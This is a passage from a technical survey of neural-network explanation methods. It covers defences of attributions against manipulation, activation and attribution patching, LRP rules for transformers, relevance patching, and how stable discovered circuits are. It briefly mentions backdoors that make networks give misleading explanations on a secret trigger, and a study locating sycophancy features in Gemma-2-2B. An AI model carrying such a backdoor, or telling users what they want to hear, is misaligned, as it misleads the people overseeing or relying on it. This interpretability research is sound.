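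Another approach penalizes curvature during training. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) combined such a penalty with softplus and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. On CIFAR-10, the combination kept explanations more stable than any of the three alone. Their main test used random noise, though, and a deliberate attack is harder to resist. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) widens the gaps between the features' scores instead of penalizing curvature, so an attacker has to change the scores more to reverse their order.

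Curvature penalties require a lot of computation. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that training with a large learning rate, which updates the weights in bigger steps, also reduces curvature with almost no extra computation. An explicit penalty gave the highest accuracy but took about four times as long. Large learning rates often did not help explanations that use a transformer's softmax attention weights, and could even make them less robust. The study covers gradient and attention methods, so it doesn't show how much DeepLIFT or LRP would gain.

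### Projection and certified explanations

Smoothing does not address the freedom that Anders and colleagues exploit. Their defence removes the part of an explanation that points away from the data. In the bank example, it turns the gradients of both formulas into about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), which again shows the importance of gender.

For images, the projection first requires estimating which directions lead along the data. For MNIST digits, Anders and colleagues did this by comparing each picture with similar ones. CIFAR-10 pictures were too different from each other, so they trained additional networks to find the directions, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They expect ImageNet to be difficult. When they retrained networks specifically to mislead the projected explanations, they had much less success than before, but the projection did not block the attack completely.

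Baniecki and Biecek also describe averaging the heatmaps of several methods, which helps when an attacker has targeted only one of them. Heo and colleagues' results suggest that it matters which methods are averaged, since an attack on LRP often distorted the plain gradient's heatmaps too. The strongest guarantees in the survey come from certified explanations, which come with a proof that no image, or no set of weights, within stated limits can produce a misleading result. Wicker and colleagues tested this approach with DeepLIFT, but on small networks and on data such as credit records and MNIST digits. The survey found no clear defence against backdoors, where a network gives misleading explanations only for inputs that contain a secret pattern.

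## Language models: choosing the contrasting prompt and the score

A language model predicts the next token of a text, usually a word or part of a word, by giving every token in its vocabulary a logit. To learn how it reaches a prediction, researchers often attribute the output to components inside the network instead of to the input. They still need a reference, usually a contrasting prompt, and an explained output, which they call a score or metric.

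A standard test case is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A model can get this right by detecting that "John" appears twice and predicting the other name.

Most language models are transformers. For each token of the prompt, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

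### Activation patching

**Activation patching** tests a component by changing its activation and measuring the effect on the output. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on a contrasting prompt. For example, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer.
3. Run the contrasting prompt again, but give one component its saved activation from the first run.

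If the third run moves the output back towards "Mary", the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the effect on a logit difference as a share of the gap between the prompts:

(S_patched − S_contrasting) / (S_original − S_contrasting)

A value of 0 means the activation had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the original output.

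Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that this share can mislead. Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the contrasting one. A change that merely erases all information about the names brings the difference to 0, which counts as restoring half the gap.

The direction of the swap matters too. A researcher can restore an original activation in the contrasting run, or insert a contrasting activation into the original run. Suppose components A and B are both active on the original prompt and inactive on the contrasting one, and the output is either 0 or 1:

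| The output is 1 when | Effect of restoring A | Effect of removing A |
|---|---|---|
| A or B is active | 1 | 0 |
| A and B are both active | 0 | 1 |

Swapping B has the same effects. The output differs by 1 between the prompts, but the effects of A and B add up to either 2 or 0, so activation patching does not satisfy completeness.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. **Attribution patching**, the approximation that Nanda introduced, estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass:

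effect ≈ (a − a′) · ∂S/∂a

Here a is a component's activation on the original prompt and a′ its activation on the contrasting prompt. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster when applied to every attention head in GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt.

The formula is gradient×input applied to hidden activations, with the difference from a reference replacing the raw value. The contrasting prompt supplies the reference activation a′, so a component with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, just as a black pixel does with a black reference. If only the second "John" changes, every position before it scores zero, even though the model needs the first "Mary" to answer.

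Saturation also causes errors. For the function from the first section, 1 − ReLU(1 − a), with a′ = 0 and a = 2, swapping the activation changes the output by 1. Nanda's version takes the gradient at the reference and estimates a change of 2. Other versions take it at the original prompt and estimate 0. Averaging the gradient between the two points gives the correct answer, 1.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a method that uses this average to score the connections between components. The method moves in a straight line between the two prompts' embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent their tokens. It is a form of integrated gradients with the contrasting prompt as the reference.

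In tests on the indirect-object task, Nanda found that attribution patching approximated activation patching well for attention heads but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP. For connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the estimates correlate only weakly with the true effects (R² = 0.27) and are about twice as large. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components.

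### What to compare the prompt with

A reference need not come from a particular prompt. It can also be zero or an average activation.

| Reference | What it keeps | What it removes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero activations | Nothing | Everything the component contributes, including general grammar | Zero is arbitrary, and the model may never produce it |
| Average activations over similar prompts | What those prompts share | What varies between them, such as the names | The result depends on which prompts are in the average |
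| Random noise added to a name | The rest of the sentence | The name | The model never saw such inputs in training |
| Three new names | The sentence structure | The original names and the repetition | The new prompt has no correct answer |
| Second "John" changed to "Mary" | Both names and their positions | Which name appears twice | Components that recognize names or the task score zero |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* why researchers may not want to remove all information. Replacing activations with their average over indirect-object sentences removes what varies between those sentences but leaves general grammar processing intact. Using an average over ordinary text would presumably remove more, including the information that the next word should be a name.

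The reference also helps to define the task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate components, gives the example of replacing a name with a random one. The task is then to prefer the correct name to a random name, rather than simply to produce the correct name.

Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found three heads, called name movers, that copy the right name to the output. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of them when they changed just the second "John" to "Mary", whether they measured probability or logit difference. They detected all three with almost every technique they tried when they replaced the two names in the first clause with random ones. They suggest that the first comparison traces information about which name is the answer or where it stands, while the second traces the names themselves.

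Adding noise caused a different problem. On the original prompts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to "Mary". With noise added to the second "John", they gave 26% to "Mary" and 21% to the first "John". With a swapped name, their attention followed its usual pattern but went to the other name. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers recovered the whole logit difference when the name was swapped, but only about half of it when noise was added. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend realistic replacements. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly advises removing the relevant information and keeping everything else as close to the original as possible.

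### Logit, probability or logit difference

A simplified model with three heads shows that the reference and the explained output interact. A name head adds 2 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John". A copying head adds 3 to the logit of the correct name, and a suppressing head subtracts 1 from it. On the original prompt, the correct name is "Mary", so the logits are 4 for "Mary", 2 for "John" and 0 for the only other word in the vocabulary.

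The table shows how much each output falls when one head's activation in the original run is replaced by its reference value. A negative number means the output rises.

| Reference | Head | Logit of "Mary" | Probability of "Mary" | "Mary" logit minus "John" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Name | 2 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Zero | Copying | 3 | 0.62 | 3 |
| Zero | Suppressing | −1 | −0.08 | −1 |
| Swapped name | Name | 0 | 0 | 0 |
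| Swapped name | Copying | 3 | 0.85 | 6 |
| Swapped name | Suppressing | −1 | −0.11 | −2 |

The name head helps the model predict "Mary", but it does not show up in the attributions if either the output explained is the logit difference or the reference is the prompt with the swapped name. Leaving it out is useful for explaining why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John". Explaining why the model predicts a name at all requires both a different reference, such as zero, and a different output, such as the logit of "Mary".

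Swapping the name in the contrasting prompt doubles the copying head's effect on the logit difference, because the reference activation then supports "John" rather than no name.

A logit difference also cancels any amount the model adds to every logit. The experiments in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, which has the same effect. However, if the model raises only the logits of names, subtracting the average over a large vocabulary leaves most of that increase in place.

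Another weakness of probability is that it cannot fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the second name, "Mary" had an average probability of 0.03 in the contrasting run, so restoring a head that suppresses "Mary" could lower it by at most 0.03. GPT-2 small has two such heads, and they found both using the logit difference but only one using probability. With three new names, the probability of "Mary" was about 0.0005 before they restored any head, and they again found both heads using the logit difference but neither using probability.

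The choice of output to explain can also change where a model seems to store information. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The MLPs' total effect at the subject's last token was 4.3 times as large as at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.2 times as large when measured by logit difference.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) also discusses the pitfalls of different metrics. The logit difference has since become a common choice. Mueller and colleagues use it in their benchmark, though they note that no choice is perfect.

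### Adapting LRP to transformers

Attribution patching depends on gradients, which normalization layers and attention heads make unreliable in transformers (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022, *XAI for Transformers*).

A normalization layer typically subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling every number hardly changes the result, so the gradient in that direction is almost zero. Gradient×input therefore loses nearly all the relevance at this layer. The fraction that remains is ε/(Var + ε), where Var is the variance of the numbers and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.000001, about a millionth remains.

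Ali and colleagues treat the divisor as a constant, which makes the layer linear and preserves the relevance. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives the same rule from a Taylor expansion with a root point of zero. With these values, the layer's slope at zero is 1,000, but the layer multiplies the input by about 1. The rule works only because it rescales the contributions afterwards, which cancels the error.

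An attention head computes a weighted sum of information from different positions, with weights that also depend on the prompt. Ali and colleagues treat these weights as constants too, so relevance passes only to the information that the head copies. When a name mover copies "Mary", this rule assigns relevance to "Mary" but none to the second "John" for making the head attend to "Mary".

AttnLRP does explain the weights. It gives half the relevance of each product to the weight and half to the copied information, as Shapley values with a reference of zero would. The half for the weights then passes back through the softmax that computes them from attention scores:

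Rᵢ = xᵢ(rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ rⱼ)

where xᵢ is the attention score for position i, sᵢ is the resulting weight and rᵢ is the relevance that arrives at that weight. Achtibat and colleagues expand the softmax at the actual input instead of at zero, because it returns equal weights, not zeros, when every score is zero. A bias term absorbs the rest of the relevance.

This step is still gradient×input despite the different root point, so its result depends on the zero point of the scores. Suppose two positions have scores of 2 and 0, and their weights receive relevances of 1 and 0. The rule then assigns the scores relevances of 0.24 and 0. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged but changes the scores' relevances to 0.36 and −0.12.

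AttnLRP did well in a test of next-word prediction with Llama 2. Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the gap between the two output curves, where a larger gap is better. AttnLRP scored 10.93, the rule with constant attention weights 7.85, integrated gradients 4.05 and gradient×input 0.18. Like the deletion tests on photographs, this test has its own reference, which is the value that replaces the tokens.

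### Relevance patching

**Relevance patching** (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025, *RelP*) combines these rules with a contrasting prompt. It keeps the difference a − a′ from attribution patching but replaces the gradient with an LRP coefficient, which is an activation's relevance divided by the activation.

They use the zero rule for linear layers and the constant divisor for normalization. For an activation function f, the coefficient is f(z)/z, the average slope of f between zero and the original value z. They apply no special rule to attention.

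Relevance patching therefore has two references, the contrasting prompt for the difference and an implicit zero for the coefficient. Consider GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, with an input of −1 on the original prompt and 2 on the contrasting one. Its output rises by 2.11. The estimated change is a fall of 0.25 using the gradient at the original prompt, and a rise of 0.48 using the LRP coefficient. DeepLIFT's Rescale multiplier would give the exact change, because it uses the values from both prompts.

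Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested eight models on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. In each pair, the contrasting prompt swapped the subject and the indirect object, and the explained output was a logit difference. For four of the models, the table shows how attribution patching (first number in each cell) and relevance patching (second number) correlated with true activation patching.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
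|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

Relevance patching did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models. The exception was attention in GPT-2 small. Relevance patching's correlations were weakest for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so it is unclear how well the method would work on much larger ones.

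Both methods used the same prompts and explained the same output, so the improvement came from the coefficients. Activation patching also used those prompts, so a high correlation with it does not show that they were the right prompts to compare.

On a second task, matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared relevance patching with integrated gradients in a small model, Pythia-70M. The components found by the two methods reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, but integrated gradients needed ten steps for each calculation.

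### How much the discovered circuit changes

Researchers often use these scores to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. To test whether the circuit works alone, they keep the highest-scoring connections and replace the activations elsewhere with reference values. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same testing procedure. They concluded that a circuit's measured performance depends partly on the procedure.

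In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied the reference but kept the explained output fixed within each task. The following counts for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct come from their circuit sizes and overlap scores. Each row compares a circuit that used average activations as the reference with one that used activations from a contrasting prompt.

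| Task | Connections with average reference | Connections with contrasting prompt | Connections in both | Predictions that differ from the full model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6 | 7 | 2 | 82%, 69% |
| Verb agreement | 24 | 25 | 24 | 73%, 75% |
| Choosing a later year | 28 | 16 | 16 | 19%, 20% |

(In the first row, the averages are separate for each position in the prompt.)

The circuits for the indirect object have little in common, but neither reproduces the model well, so their difference is weak evidence that the model's real mechanism depends on the reference. The circuits for choosing a later year are much more accurate. The reference changed how many connections the method included in them, but the smaller circuit lies entirely within the larger.

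The choice of examples also causes some variation. When Méloux and colleagues kept the settings fixed and resampled the prompts, two circuits shared on average only 56% of the connections found in either. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes similar changes when researchers replace a few examples with equivalent ones, and proposes circuits with a mathematical guarantee of stability.

Different circuits can also perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models on a copying task, varying how common the copied tokens were. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

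*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found something similar when it varied the reference for ESM-3, a model trained on proteins instead of text. It compared several ways of altering a protein sequence to find the components that detect repeats. The resulting circuits shared a core set of components, but one way of altering the sequence produced smaller circuits because it ranked the relevant components higher.

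A badly matched reference can make the search for features fail. *CircuitSteer* (2026) looks in Gemma-2-2B for the features behind sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The test prompts were multiple-choice questions. When the contrasting prompts were ordinary text from Wikipedia or the web, the method could no longer isolate the features specific to sycophancy, because the two sets of prompts also differed in format.

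The score used to judge a circuit can exaggerate its failures. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes extremely poor results on single prompts to the metric, which tends to give the worst scores where the model's own behaviour is weakest. Dividing the error in the logit difference by the gap between two prompts can have this effect. An error of 0.5 is 12.5% of a gap of 4, but 250% of a gap of 0.2.

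Méloux and colleagues recommend varying the reference and reporting how much the circuit changes. They also suggest resampling the prompts at least 100 times and, as a tentative standard, calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 80%.
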